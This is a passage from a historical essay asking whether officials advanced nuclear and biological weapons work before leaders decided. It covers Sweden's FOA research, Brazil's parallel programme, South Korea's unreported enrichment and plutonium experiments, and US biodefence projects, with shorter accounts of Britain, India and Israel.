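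In July 1958, FOA gave the politicians two programmes to choose from. The device programme, to be used if they approved the bomb, needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor, and might produce a prototype in 1966. The protection programme, to be used if they rejected it, needed 283 people and 100 million kronor, and included making plutonium, although not necessarily of weapons grade. Parliament rejected the bomb and chose the protection programme, which still had more than two-thirds of the device programme's staff and over four-fifths of its budget. An outsider who saw only the totals could hardly have told which programme parliament had chosen.

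The government called its policy "freedom of action". It argued that the technology was not yet ready for a decision, so Sweden could wait and watch the international situation. Protection research would meanwhile keep the country from falling far behind, in case it later wanted the bomb. This hedging was debated openly, and parliament approved it. It also spared Erlander from disappointing either wing of his party.

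FOA now had to limit its research to protection while keeping open the option to build a bomb, and these duties conflicted. The option was of little use unless somebody knew how long a bomb would take to build and what it would cost, and finding this out looked very much like preparing to build one. FOA considered the limit far too narrow for this work.

Even without freedom of action, it would have been hard to keep protection research separate from design research. To advise on shelters, tanks or the dispersal of troops, researchers have to estimate the blast, heat and radiation of an enemy's weapon. These depend on how the weapon works, so researchers need a fairly good theoretical understanding of bombs, which would also help a designer. In December 1959 a committee of the Social Democratic party conceded that nobody could separate the two kinds of research cleanly. It wanted the government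 to issue guidelines and to rule on doubtful cases itself. It also thought no decision on design research was needed before 1963.

Jonter finds the cost estimates hardest to defend as protection research. Unlike knowing how a bomb works, knowing the price of a Swedish plutonium plant does not help people shelter from a bomb.

### Work under the protection label

In 1959 FOA opened a plutonium laboratory at Ursvik and set up a new department solely for protection research. In September it asked AE to investigate the technical and economic conditions for producing weapons-grade plutonium from Swedish uranium and heavy water not subject to inspection.

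For the budget year 1960–61 FOA requested a further 5.6 million kronor, expressly to prepare the basis for a weapon design. Sven Andersson, the defence minister, refused because this would conflict with the government's 1958 position. But he also said that the existing research was too narrow and promised a wider programme. The directive for that programme, dated May 1960, required FOA to study the effects of nuclear weapons, the conditions for their use in combat and the means of protection. It prohibited research aimed at obtaining technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons.

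The studies that followed went well beyond shelters. AE completed detailed reports on a Swedish plutonium factory, including costs and staff numbers, and further reports in 1961 covered plutonium production at two planned power reactors, Ågesta and Marviken. The aircraft maker SAAB used data from FOA to examine a ground-based missile that could carry a nuclear charge. FOA also answered a question from the commander of the army about how small a nuclear shell could be. Jonter lists eight investigations by AE into which reactor would be best for weapons-grade plutonium, six of them from 1960 or later.

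The most thorough study was produced in February 1962 by a "nuclear device group" preparing the Supreme Commander's next defence plan, with FOA closely involved. It estimated that a hundred tactical weapons, relatively small ones for use against invading forces, would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 per cent of the defence budget if spread over 1965–75. The group recommended that Sweden acquire the capability gradually. Under this proposal, the government would postpone its final decision but take every step that could shorten the wait afterwards, and it would lift the restrictions on research one by one.

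From the budget year 1962–63, FOA's instructions no longer included the ban on research for manufacture. No record explains why, and the research programmes changed little.

FOA's plutonium stock remained small. In the 1960s it had about 600 grams on loan from another European country, far less than a weapon would need.

### How the option closed

Low American prices for enriched uranium did much to end the Swedish plan. The civilian engineers wanted the American fuel for Marviken, but buying it would give Washington the right to inspect, and Marviken could then no longer supply a weapons programme. The military side had so little control over the reactors that it could not make the civilian side pay more for fuel that suited a bomb.

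The low prices may have been deliberate. SKI's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (1999), an earlier report by Jonter, describes how American officials tried between 1945 and 1953 to keep Sweden from getting materials and know-how for nuclear weapons. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided to try to prevent Sweden from gaining nuclear weapons capability at all. In a conversation recorded in January 1963, Jan Rydberg, an FOA chemist, told Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, about the Swedish suspicions over prices. Seaborg denied any political motive and asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. Rydberg said Sweden had no such programme, but that its protection research produced knowledge that would be useful if it ever decided to have one.

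By 1965 the officers were complaining that freedom of action was too vague to plan with. They wanted design work and stocks of raw materials such as heavy water, which would cost 50 million kronor. FOA drew up a matching research plan and asked for 6 million kronor. In the 1966 budget the government gave it 3 million, for other kinds of defence research, and parliament agreed. Jonter dates the practical end of the weapons plans to this refusal, two years before their formal end.

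Sweden took until 1972 to wind down its nuclear weapons research. This work fell from 26.5 per cent of FOA's research in 1965–66 to 20 per cent in 1967–68. The 1968 defence bill stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. In August that year the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it ratified the treaty in January 1970. FOA moved people and equipment into materials research. By the time of its 1971–72 annual report, it had shut down the plutonium work at Ursvik and cleaned the laboratories. Protection research continued on a smaller scale, and many of the scientists turned to disarmament.

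The last experiments complicate this account. The Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report* (1985) reports the defence research authority's statement that it carried out ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972. The authority said it was studying how conventional explosives affect plutonium, and that the plutonium did not detonate. Even if that was the only purpose, researchers were still combining plutonium with explosives four years after Sweden signed the treaty. Jonter's chronology records only that FOA's plutonium experiments ended in 1972.

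### The disclosure and the inquiry

A 1970 government white book on atomic energy policy had 16 lines on the weapons plans in its 215 pages. The technical magazine *Ny Teknik* published the wider story on 25 April 1985. Its reporter, Christer Larsson, had spent a year challenging the classification of secret documents and interviewing hundreds of people. Larsson (1985) wrote in *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb* that the public and parliament had known nothing of the weapons work, and that only a handful of technicians, officers and leading politicians were familiar with it. Until the story appeared, the government had rejected claims that such work was under way in the 1960s.

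Within two days of publication, the defence minister, Anders Thunborg, appointed Olof Forssberg, the senior lawyer in his own ministry, to investigate. Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive, and his 1987 report rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He found that FOA had followed the government's rules, that the government knew what the research contained, and that it had kept parliament informed. He thought protection was the main motive but accepted that keeping open the possibility of a Swedish bomb was an important second motive until 1968. The papers behind his report stayed secret until May 1995, so outsiders had little means of checking it before then.

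Jonter began his work in 1998, when Sweden signed an agreement giving the International Atomic Energy Agency wider rights of inspection. SKI wanted to show the agency that all weapons research had stopped. It may therefore have had reason to welcome a reassuring account of the years after 1968, but it had little reason to want proof that FOA had broken the rules around 1960. The survey also became the subject of an agency task, according to SKI's *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions* (2003).

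| Question | Larsson | Forssberg | Jonter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did FOA exceed the limit? | Yes, as part of a deliberate plan | No | Yes, on a few occasions |
| Did the government know? | An inner circle did, but other ministers did not | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Did parliament know? | No, the inner circle misled it | Yes, the government informed it | Its defence committee could see the secret papers, but most members never looked |
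| Which aims led the reactor programme? | Military | Civilian | Mostly civilian |

Opponents of nuclear power still repeat Larsson's version. Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, describes the reactor programme as a weapons programme in civilian disguise. Marviken's fate is evidence against this, as is the design of Ågesta, which AE built without equipment that regular production of weapons-grade plutonium would have required.

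### Was the limit broken?

Forssberg defends FOA by arguing that parliament's 1958 ban covered only research aimed directly at design, and that work on the effects of weapons was permitted even if a designer could also use the results. The bill's wording supports him, because it excludes research "aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" and does little else to define the boundary. There is also some evidence that people at the time took the limit seriously. FOA asked for money for design work and accepted the minister's refusal. In 1962 the nuclear device group was still asking for permission to study design details that the protection programme covered only in part, which would have been a strange request if FOA had already been studying them freely.

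Jonter's case for a breach rests mainly on the 1960 directive, whose wording was stricter. The directive prohibited research aimed at technical and economic information for manufacture. AE's reports for FOA supplied such information for every step of plutonium production. According to Jonter, Forssberg never discusses in detail how to interpret the directive's wording.

Jonter offers two possible justifications for FOA's conduct. The Supreme Commander was not bound by the directive and needed the information, so FOA may have been passing his questions on to AE. Or the directive may have banned research aimed at manufacture but let FOA draw on permitted research when someone asked it about manufacture. Jonter finds neither very convincing, because a limit has little effect if people can avoid it by having a different client place the order or by wording the request carefully.

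The dates weaken Jonter's main example. FOA commissioned the plutonium studies in September 1959, eight months before the directive. AE finished one of the reports on 28 April 1960, a week before the directive, and Jonter dates the factory study to June in one note and August in another. The directive applied to a budget year that began in July. FOA could have cancelled the order, but much of this work was done under the looser rule of 1958. The 1961 reports on Ågesta and Marviken are better evidence of a breach, because the ban had been in force for months by then.

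Forssberg and Jonter also disagree about why the ban disappeared. Forssberg suggests that ministers let the directives lapse because they had been stricter than parliament intended, which would mean that FOA could have broken them and still obeyed parliament. Jonter asks why, in that case, the party committee and the defence minister had wanted to extend the research that parliament approved in 1958. He thinks the government needed the forbidden information to keep its options open, and that ministers quietly dropped the ban because they did not dare to ask an increasingly hostile parliament for permission.

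They disagree more about interpretation than about facts, since many of Jonter's references are to the papers that Forssberg collected. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped Jonter get documents declassified, also rejected parts of his analysis of the protection research. Jonter's reading of the directive is the more natural one, and he is probably right that FOA exceeded its limits a few times. But officials were not defying an unsuspecting government, because Andersson, who had refused the money for design work, was deeply involved in defence planning and must have known roughly what the studies were about.

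Larsson claimed that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first bomb. Jonter thinks six months is far too short, because Sweden had no plant for separating plutonium and not enough uranium and heavy water free of foreign inspection. He believes Sweden could have produced a weapon within about two years of a decision to build one. In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), he puts the time at "a few years".

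In 2001 Jonter concluded that Sweden had never had a nuclear weapons programme, because his definition required a political decision to start one. In a later paper, published in Japanese, he writes that Sweden began an ambitious plan to develop nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Under the 2001 definition, a country could make every preparation short of producing the plutonium, as he says Sweden more or less did, and still have no programme.

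## What happened in Brazil, South Korea and the United States?

Brazilians, like Swedes, still argue about whether their country ever had a nuclear weapons programme, though outsiders mostly assume it did. According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, Brazil's political, technical and intellectual elites have never agreed on whether it did, even though the country's president took photographers to what his aides suggested was a nuclear test site.

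The Brazilian officers behind that site acted before the civilian president had made a decision, possibly with the approval of the generals who had been president before him. If the South Korean government's account is true, the head of a state institute there let his scientists enrich uranium without telling any minister. In the United States, the CIA and the Pentagon built a model germ bomb and a small germ factory to study what an enemy might do, and the White House learned of the bomb only after work on it had begun.

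### Brazil's parallel programme

The armed forces ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985. *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, an encyclopaedia article, says the secret nuclear work began because the regime was dissatisfied with the technology that developed countries were willing to transfer. It dates the navy's project to 1979 and says the army, the air force and civilian institutions had their own projects. Together these became known as the parallel programme because they ran alongside the official nuclear power programme.

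The services tried different routes to nuclear material. The navy built centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The air force worked on enrichment with lasers, and the army worked on a graphite reactor, the type that France had used to make plutonium. The navy got furthest, enriching its first milligrams of uranium in 1982. Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes a laboratory plant in São Paulo and the first part of an industrial-scale plant at Aramar, the navy's research centre. Either plant could have made uranium for bombs, but Carnegie does not think either did. The navy also wanted enriched uranium for a reactor to drive submarines.

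Some of the money came through secret bank accounts code-named "delta", which hid the spending from Congress and the public. *Does Brazil have the Bomb?*, WISE International's review of a book by the journalist Tania Malheiros, reports that she was the first to uncover the accounts. As in Israel, though, irregular payments do not necessarily mean that the country's leader did not know what was happening.

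The hardest part of the Brazilian case to establish is what the presidents approved. Under the dictatorship the president was a general, so officers could have had his consent without any discussion in cabinet. Fox News reported that José Sarney, who in 1985 became the first civilian president after the dictatorship, said on television twenty years later that he had scrapped a programme to build an atomic bomb when he came to power. If so, the programme already existed under the generals, and Sarney knew about it from the start of his presidency.

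José Luiz Santana, who ran Brazil's nuclear energy commission under the next president, Fernando Collor, contradicted Sarney within the month. He said the military was still working on a bomb when Collor took office in 1990, and hoped to test it underground that September. According to MercoPress' *The Brazilian Navy's atomic bomb ambition* (2005), Santana said his team had found uranium, a detonator and a sphere to hold the nuclear explosive.

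Both men could be right. Sarney may have ordered an end to bomb work, and officers may have defied him. He may also have exaggerated what he did. Each man was recalling events from at least fifteen years earlier, and each account credited its teller, or the president he had served, with helping to stop the bomb. Carnegie doubts that Brazil's plants had made any bomb-grade uranium, which further weakens Santana's account of an imminent test. The officers might have got the uranium elsewhere, or planned to test only the other components, but a full nuclear explosion that September seems unlikely.

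The evidence about the enrichment is firmer. Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear History* recounts that in 1988 Sarney's government arranged for Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, to tour the Aramar plant. Showing a sensitive plant to a rival country's president implies that the government knew about it and was prepared to answer for it, so the navy's enrichment had Sarney's approval by then at the latest.

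The shaft was at an air force base at Cachimbo, in a remote part of the Amazon. The Brazilian press reported it in 1986, so Sarney must have known about it for most of his term. He left it in place, but that did not amount to authorising a bomb.

Brazil's Congress approved a new constitution in 1988 that limited all nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. After that, no president could lawfully have ordered a nuclear weapon, even in secret. An officer might still have argued that a test explosion was peaceful, as India did in 1974.

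In September 1990 Collor flew officials and photographers to Cachimbo and, as the heads of the three armed services watched, threw two shovels of lime into the shaft to bury the programme symbolically. Carnegie dates this to the 17th, and Arms Control Wonk to the 18th. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil was giving up nuclear test explosions, even peaceful ones. Congress investigated the parallel programme the same year, more than a decade after the navy had started work.

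Under Collor the programme also lost its privileged funding, but the navy's enrichment project survived and is the only one of the services' projects that succeeded in the long run. Carnegie calls what Collor ended a "nuclear weapons option program", which is probably the fairest description. The navy's part looks like hedging approved by at least one president. The Cachimbo shaft is harder to explain as hedging, and it is still unclear who authorised it.

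### South Korea's experiments

Three armed services worked on Brazil's programme for over a decade. The South Korean laser experiments involved about 14 scientists and produced a fifth of a gram of enriched uranium, but the evidence about them is much better because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the sites, question the scientists and test the material.

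The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state body in Daejeon, was developing a technique that vaporises a metal and uses lasers to separate its isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses). The institute had used it on non-nuclear metals such as gadolinium, and in early 2000 its scientists tried it on uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily.

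South Korea told the agency about these experiments on 23 August 2004. The inspectors' inquiries then widened, and IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) lists several kinds of work that the country had failed to report:

| Work | Date | Amounts | How the agency learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 grams of uranium oxide, barely enriched, to 0.72% uranium-235 | It asked, after finding a lead in open sources |
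| Plutonium separation | 1981–82 | About 0.7 grams of plutonium in 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium; how much the scientists separated is unknown | Its samples contained traces of plutonium |
| Making uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | South Korea admitted it during the inspections |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 milligrams, enriched to 10.2% on average and up to 77% | South Korea declared it |

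These are tiny amounts. The agency's usual yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, over a million times what the laser experiments yielded. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, more than eleven thousand times what was in the irradiated uranium. The 77 per cent enrichment still attracted attention, because most power reactors need uranium enriched to no more than about 5 per cent. South Korean officials denied having made any bomb-grade uranium. The Los Angeles Times (2004) pointed out that weapons usually use uranium enriched to between 80 and 90 per cent, so the most enriched Korean material fell just short of that range.

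The South Korean authorities said that scientists had done all this without the government's knowledge or authorisation. They said that only the president of KAERI had authorised the laser work, as part of a wider project on isotopes, whose budget presumably also paid for it. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* gives a similar account, in which KAERI told the science ministry nothing until late June 2004. It suggests that KAERI thought it could conceal the experiments because the quantity was so small.

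Several diplomats at the agency objected to calling the scientists rogue, telling The Independent that they were government employees at a government-run facility. The objection is fair, but it does not show that any minister knew about the work, because the head of a state institute can start such work without a minister's involvement.

The government's conduct towards the inspectors is harder to reconcile with its claim. The agency asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It let inspectors in during March 2004 but did not allow them to take samples, and it kept assuring them that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Someone in authority made these decisions, but the first two visits were voluntary, so officials who knew nothing could have refused them simply to protect the institute's technology. They could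 also have relied on KAERI's word about what the lasers were for, although the inspectors were asking about that very point.

The plutonium work raises more doubts. In November 1997 the agency found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a shielded laboratory at a research reactor in Seoul. It treated the result with caution because it had only recently begun using the technique there, and raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. The laser enrichment began in January 2000. The government did not admit the plutonium experiment until 31 March 2004, in a letter sent after more samples had confirmed the finding.

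Some of the old records were also false. A South Korean inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the uranium as being in the reactor core, although scientists had already removed and dissolved it. In 1983 South Korea reported it to the agency as discarded material that had never been irradiated. The scientists may have misled their own government as well as the inspectors. South Korean officials said no operating records or technical reports of the separation remained, so the claim that ministers knew nothing in 1982 rests largely on what people said 22 years later.

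For the laser experiments, the claim is fairly plausible. South Korea's additional protocol came into force in February 2004. Such an agreement requires a country to declare more of its nuclear work and gives inspectors wider access. The government says it discovered the experiments in June, and it reported them with its first declaration in August. Preparing such a declaration is a likely way for a ministry to find out what an institute has been doing. But the claim does not explain the refused visits very well, and it is even weaker for the plutonium.

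The agency's board of governors, which represents its member states, closed its discussion on 26 November 2004. The board called the failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no indication that the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The board did not find South Korea in "non-compliance", the formal verdict that would have sent the case to the UN Security Council. It also did not say whether it believed that ministers had not been told about the work.

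There is little evidence that the scientists were trying to build a weapon. South Korea said that those who separated the plutonium did so purely out of scientific interest. This may be true, and it would make the work less alarming, but if South Korea had later wanted a bomb, it would still have had people who had tried both enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

### Three American biodefence projects

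The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but allows protective work such as vaccine research. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, described secret American projects that some officials thought were close to the treaty's limits.

The CIA ran a project called Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. The agency feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale abroad. It tried to obtain one and failed, so it built a model to study. The model lacked a fuse and other parts a working bomb would need, and the CIA tested it with harmless substitutes for germs.

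In Bacchus, a Pentagon project of 1999 and 2000, staff assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert from equipment bought on the open market, again using only harmless substitutes. According to Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, they wanted to know whether a terrorist could put such a plant together without the American or any foreign government detecting it. A related aim, according to Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, was apparently to find out whether small plants give off "signatures", signs by which others could identify them.

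Jefferson was a broader project of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, and had run since 1997. In early 2001 the agency began looking into making a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it. Enemark writes that the project made the strain. But in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day the article appeared, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that nobody in the United States had made it yet and that the legal reviews and briefings to Congress were still going on. Her statement is the better evidence of where the work stood in September 2001.

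Enemark warns that the three journalists' work appears to be the only public source that identifies the projects by name, and much of it relies on anonymous officials. But the government confirmed a good deal of it. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive.

### Who judged the American projects lawful?

The CIA's own lawyers approved Clear Vision first, concluding that the treaty allowed the model because its purpose was defensive. When the White House found out, some of President Clinton's aides worried that the project's benefits did not justify the risks. A White House lawyer then led a joint assessment by several departments, which also found no violation, and the tests went ahead. Pentagon lawyers cleared the proposal to make the anthrax strain. Clarke said in general terms that all the work had gone through legal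 review, which would include Bacchus.

All these lawyers worked for the executive branch, and the first legal opinions on Clear Vision and Jefferson came from within the agency or department that wanted each project. The convention had no inspectors to offer another view. After the CIA finished its tests in 2000, officials debated the bomb model again and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the convention prohibited building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. The CIA maintained that it had the legal authority but ended the project that year.

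Enemark sides with the State Department official, based on the wording of the treaty's first article. The article bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a small amount can be lawful if the purpose is protective. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work. Enemark takes "designed" to refer to how an object is engineered, not what its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint, he says, is still designed for shooting. On this reading, Clear Vision probably broke the treaty, Bacchus was questionable, and Jefferson was the easiest to defend.

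He also offers an innocent explanation for the government's view. Unlike the treaty, the American biological weapons law of 1990 allows delivery systems for protective purposes. Officials who worked from that law might have thought Clear Vision was legitimate, even though a country cannot normally use its own laws to excuse breaching a treaty.

Experts outside the government were also divided. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the convention. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated it, told the New York Times that the research, as its reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". But Enemark cites Leonard as saying that the negotiators never meant to allow countries to build delivery devices for defence. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless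 Leonard thought that an incomplete model did not count as a delivery device.

The agencies could also rely on two standing White House memoranda. One, from November 1969, permitted research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where this was needed to develop defences. The other, from 1975, allowed studies of the country's vulnerability. Enemark notes that neither specifically permitted making new germs or turning them into weapons. As with Sweden's protection research, officials had general permission to study a threat and were left to decide how much of the weapon they could reproduce.

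### What the White House and Congress knew

The White House learned of Clear Vision after it was under way. Former Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported Bacchus to the White House. The same officials said that nobody briefed Clinton on any of the programmes, despite his strong interest in germ weapons. One former senior official in his White House conceded that somebody should have had the job of reviewing whether such projects were useful and consistent with American treaty commitments.

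Jefferson followed a more regular approval process. Its existence was never secret, although some of its details were. In September 2001, the anthrax proposal was waiting for a final decision by the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House.

Bacchus tested whether governments would notice a small plant. The White House had not noticed the one built for the test, but nobody there was looking for it, so this is weak evidence about detection. It is stronger evidence of a gap in reporting inside the government, because the Pentagon could build a plant that might embarrass the country abroad without telling the people responsible for its foreign policy.

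It is less clear what Congress knew. The CIA's spokesman, Bill Harlow, said the agency had briefed the National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional oversight committees on its work. Clarke spoke of "the appropriate congressional briefings" for the Pentagon's projects. Neither said when the briefings took place or how detailed they were. Their statements are some evidence that a few legislators knew something, but the rest of Congress probably learned of the projects from the newspaper.

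The two agencies presumably paid from their own budgets, which Congress approves each year. If so, the money came through the regular budget process, unlike the money in Brazil's delta accounts. Legislators can approve an intelligence agency's budget even when hardly any of them have heard of a particular project it covers.

Foreign governments barely reacted. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefence. Weeks earlier, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have opened some biodefence sites to international inspection, probably including the contractor's Ohio laboratory chosen to make the anthrax strain. Officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection, though Clarke, when asked, flatly denied any connection.

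### The three cases side by side

The three cases differ more clearly in motive than in secrecy. Only in Brazil is there much evidence that anyone wanted a weapon, but the Brazilian record of who authorised what is the poorest of the three. South Korea has the clearest example of an agency head acting alone, if its government told the truth, but there is little sign of a plan for a bomb. The American agencies knew what they were building and why, but they and their critics disagreed about whether a defensive purpose made it lawful.

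| | Brazil | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who went ahead of whom | The armed services, ahead of civilian presidents | A state institute, ahead of its ministry | The CIA and the Pentagon, ahead of the White House |
| Who knew | The services; Sarney's government knew of the enrichment by 1988 | The institute's president and about 14 scientists for the laser work; the government denies knowing | The agencies; the White House learned of Clear Vision late, and the Pentagon did not report Bacchus to it; some committees of Congress, according to the agencies |
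| Who authorised it | At least one president, for the enrichment; unclear for the test shaft | The institute's president, for the laser work; unclear for the plutonium | The agencies, on their lawyers' advice; a White House-led review later cleared Clear Vision |
| Who paid | Partly secret "delta" accounts | Presumably the institute's isotope project, for the laser work | Presumably the agencies' own budgets |
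| How it came out | Press reports, then Collor's visit to the site in 1990 | Inspectors' samples and questions, and South Korea's declaration of August 2004 | The New York Times, in September 2001 |
| Evidence of intent to build a weapon | Considerable but disputed | Slight | None; the dispute was over the treaty's limits |

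## Were these programmes really undecided, and why do they arise?

The idea that officials can commit a country to a weapon before its leaders choose one depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Officials stay in their posts longer than ministers.
2. They control the technical information, so ministers learn what is possible, and what it would cost, from the people who want to do the work.
3. They can spend money that somebody granted for a general purpose, such as research.
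4. When leaders finally have to choose, the weapon is nearly finished, and refusing it means wasting years of work.

All of this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. But of the five countries where officials supposedly led the programmes, only France comes close to supporting the whole argument.

| Country | Did officials outlast leaders? | Did they control the information? | Did they spend under general headings? | Did leaders face a nearly finished weapon? |
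|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Largely; experts wrote the plan that Mendès France received | Only at first; from 1955 ministers signed for the large sums | Yes, by 1958 |
| Sweden | No | Largely; FOA drew up both of the programmes offered in 1958 | Yes, first as research and then as protection | No |
| Brazil | Yes, through the change from military to civilian rule | Unclear | Partly secret accounts instead | Doubtful; there was a test shaft, but probably no bomb-grade uranium |
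| South Korea | Unclear | Yes, if the government's account is true | Probably, for the laser work | No |
| United States | No; most of the work fell within one presidency | Yes, for Bacchus and at first for Clear Vision | Probably | No; nobody was proposing a weapon |

Sweden fits the argument least well. Tage Erlander was prime minister from 1946 to 1969, nearly the whole life of the weapons plans, so the defence researchers could not just wait for a friendlier leader. Officials' long service may matter only where governments fall as often as they did in France, the country on which Scheinman based his thesis about permanent administrators. Billaud, who worked on the French bomb, credits the atomic energy commission's autonomy with "a continuity of views and action". He adds that the defence ministry controlled the funds for military work, which means the commission could not have paid for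 a bomb without that ministry's help.

Nearly finished work does create pressure, even when officials have not acted alone. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) gives a South African example. Research on nuclear devices began at the country's Atomic Energy Board in 1971 on the authority of one minister, the minister of mines. In May 1974 scientists tested a scale model without nuclear material. Later that year, after receiving the results, Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of devices and a secret test site.

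In Britain the pressure came from a programme that an earlier cabinet had approved. Labour's 1964 manifesto promised to renegotiate the purchase of American Polaris missiles for British submarines. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, Harold Wilson told his cabinet a month after winning the election that work on some of the submarines was too far advanced for cancellation to be realistic. Wilson may have wanted the submarines anyway and been glad of the excuse. So when a leader accepts a weapon because it is almost built, that does not show that officials manoeuvred him into it.

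### Did leaders know and keep quiet?

Leaders often knew enough to stop the work, and they may have preferred not to record a choice. An unrecorded choice keeps the option open and is easier to reverse. It also protects leaders from blame by opponents of the bomb, allies who object to it, or voters if the project fails. On this view, leaders deliberately avoided a formal decision, and officials had only as much freedom as their leaders chose to give them.

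This objection is strongest for Sweden. Sven Andersson, the defence minister, almost certainly knew what the protection research involved. Erlander's party was split over the bomb, so a clear decision either way would have lost the government support. The ban on research for manufacture also disappeared without explanation, which is consistent with ministers not wanting to record a choice.

The objection is strong for France from late 1954. Mendès France chaired the meeting that preceded the bomb bureau, and ministers signed the protocols that paid for the work. The objection is weaker for the first half of 1956, when the work continued even though Guy Mollet opposed a French bomb. He may have known about the bureau and let it continue, or he may have been told little. In Brazil, the generals who held the presidency until 1985 may have consented privately. The objection is weak for South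 Korea's laser experiments, because the work was tiny and there is no direct evidence that any minister had heard of it.

Tacit consent still leaves officials with considerable power. If a leader never makes a formal decision, officials have to settle which reactor to build, how much to spend and when to stop. They may therefore have determined what kind of weapon the country got, even if their leaders had consented to the work. Officials may also invent consent afterwards, because they have a reason to say that the minister knew if their secret work comes to light. The minister also has a reason to deny it.

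### Three secret choices by a few leaders

A few leaders had secretly decided on some of the programmes that most ministers knew nothing about. Britain has the clearest record. On 18 December 1945 a committee of ministers called GEN 75 authorised a reactor at Windscale to make plutonium, more than a year before ministers formally decided to build a bomb. The reactor's purpose was fairly clear, since in November Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had told Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him.

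The main resistance was over money. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, told GEN 75 that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on a British bomb and prevailed. Attlee then took the question of the weapon itself to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on 8 January 1947. There he, Bevin and four other ministers approved research and development on atomic weapons. Dalton and Cripps were absent, which the UK government's own historical account calls "no coincidence".

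Secrecy alone does not explain why Attlee kept the group so small. In July 1954 Churchill's full cabinet discussed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, argued about its cost and morality, and agreed on the 26th to make it. The British Academy notes that the government still kept the decision secret until the following February. Attlee's full cabinet might have kept the secret too, but it included Dalton and Cripps, who might have opposed making the bomb.

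India's test of May 1974 followed a longer struggle. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Homi Bhabha, head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for the ability to make a bomb. He claimed that India could have one in 18 months and an arsenal of fifty for less than $21 million. Sagan points out that this figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed a bomb and rebuked legislators for quoting Bhabha's cost estimates. But he compromised by approving a hedge, a classified project that would let India carry out a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a political decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed all nuclear explosives and ordered the project to stop.

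After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who favoured a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi and allied themselves with the defence laboratories, which could make the shaped explosives needed for a device. Gandhi decided on the test with a very small circle of personal advisers and nuclear scientists. According to Sagan, the defence minister learned of the test ten days beforehand and nobody asked his opinion, while the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. Nobody asked the armed forces how a nuclear weapon would affect their plans. Gandhi's approval meant that the programme was by then authorised, though secret.

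David Ben-Gurion was both prime minister and defence minister when Israel obtained its Dimona reactor from France in the late 1950s. Avner Cohen's history of the programme centres on him and two officials: Shimon Peres, who ran the defence ministry's administration, and Ernst David Bergmann, a chemist who headed the atomic energy commission. Peres and Bergmann did much of what Guillaumat and Buchalet did in France, but Ben-Gurion had ordered the work himself and kept it from almost all his other ministers.

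It is less clear what Ben-Gurion decided. He ordered a reactor that could make plutonium, but he may have wanted only the option of a bomb and left the last step to a later government. It is impossible to say because the archives are sealed.

### Evidence of ignorance and evidence of consent

If no decision was recorded, the leader may not have known about the programme, or may have known and said nothing. To tell which, we need evidence that we would expect to find in one case but not the other.

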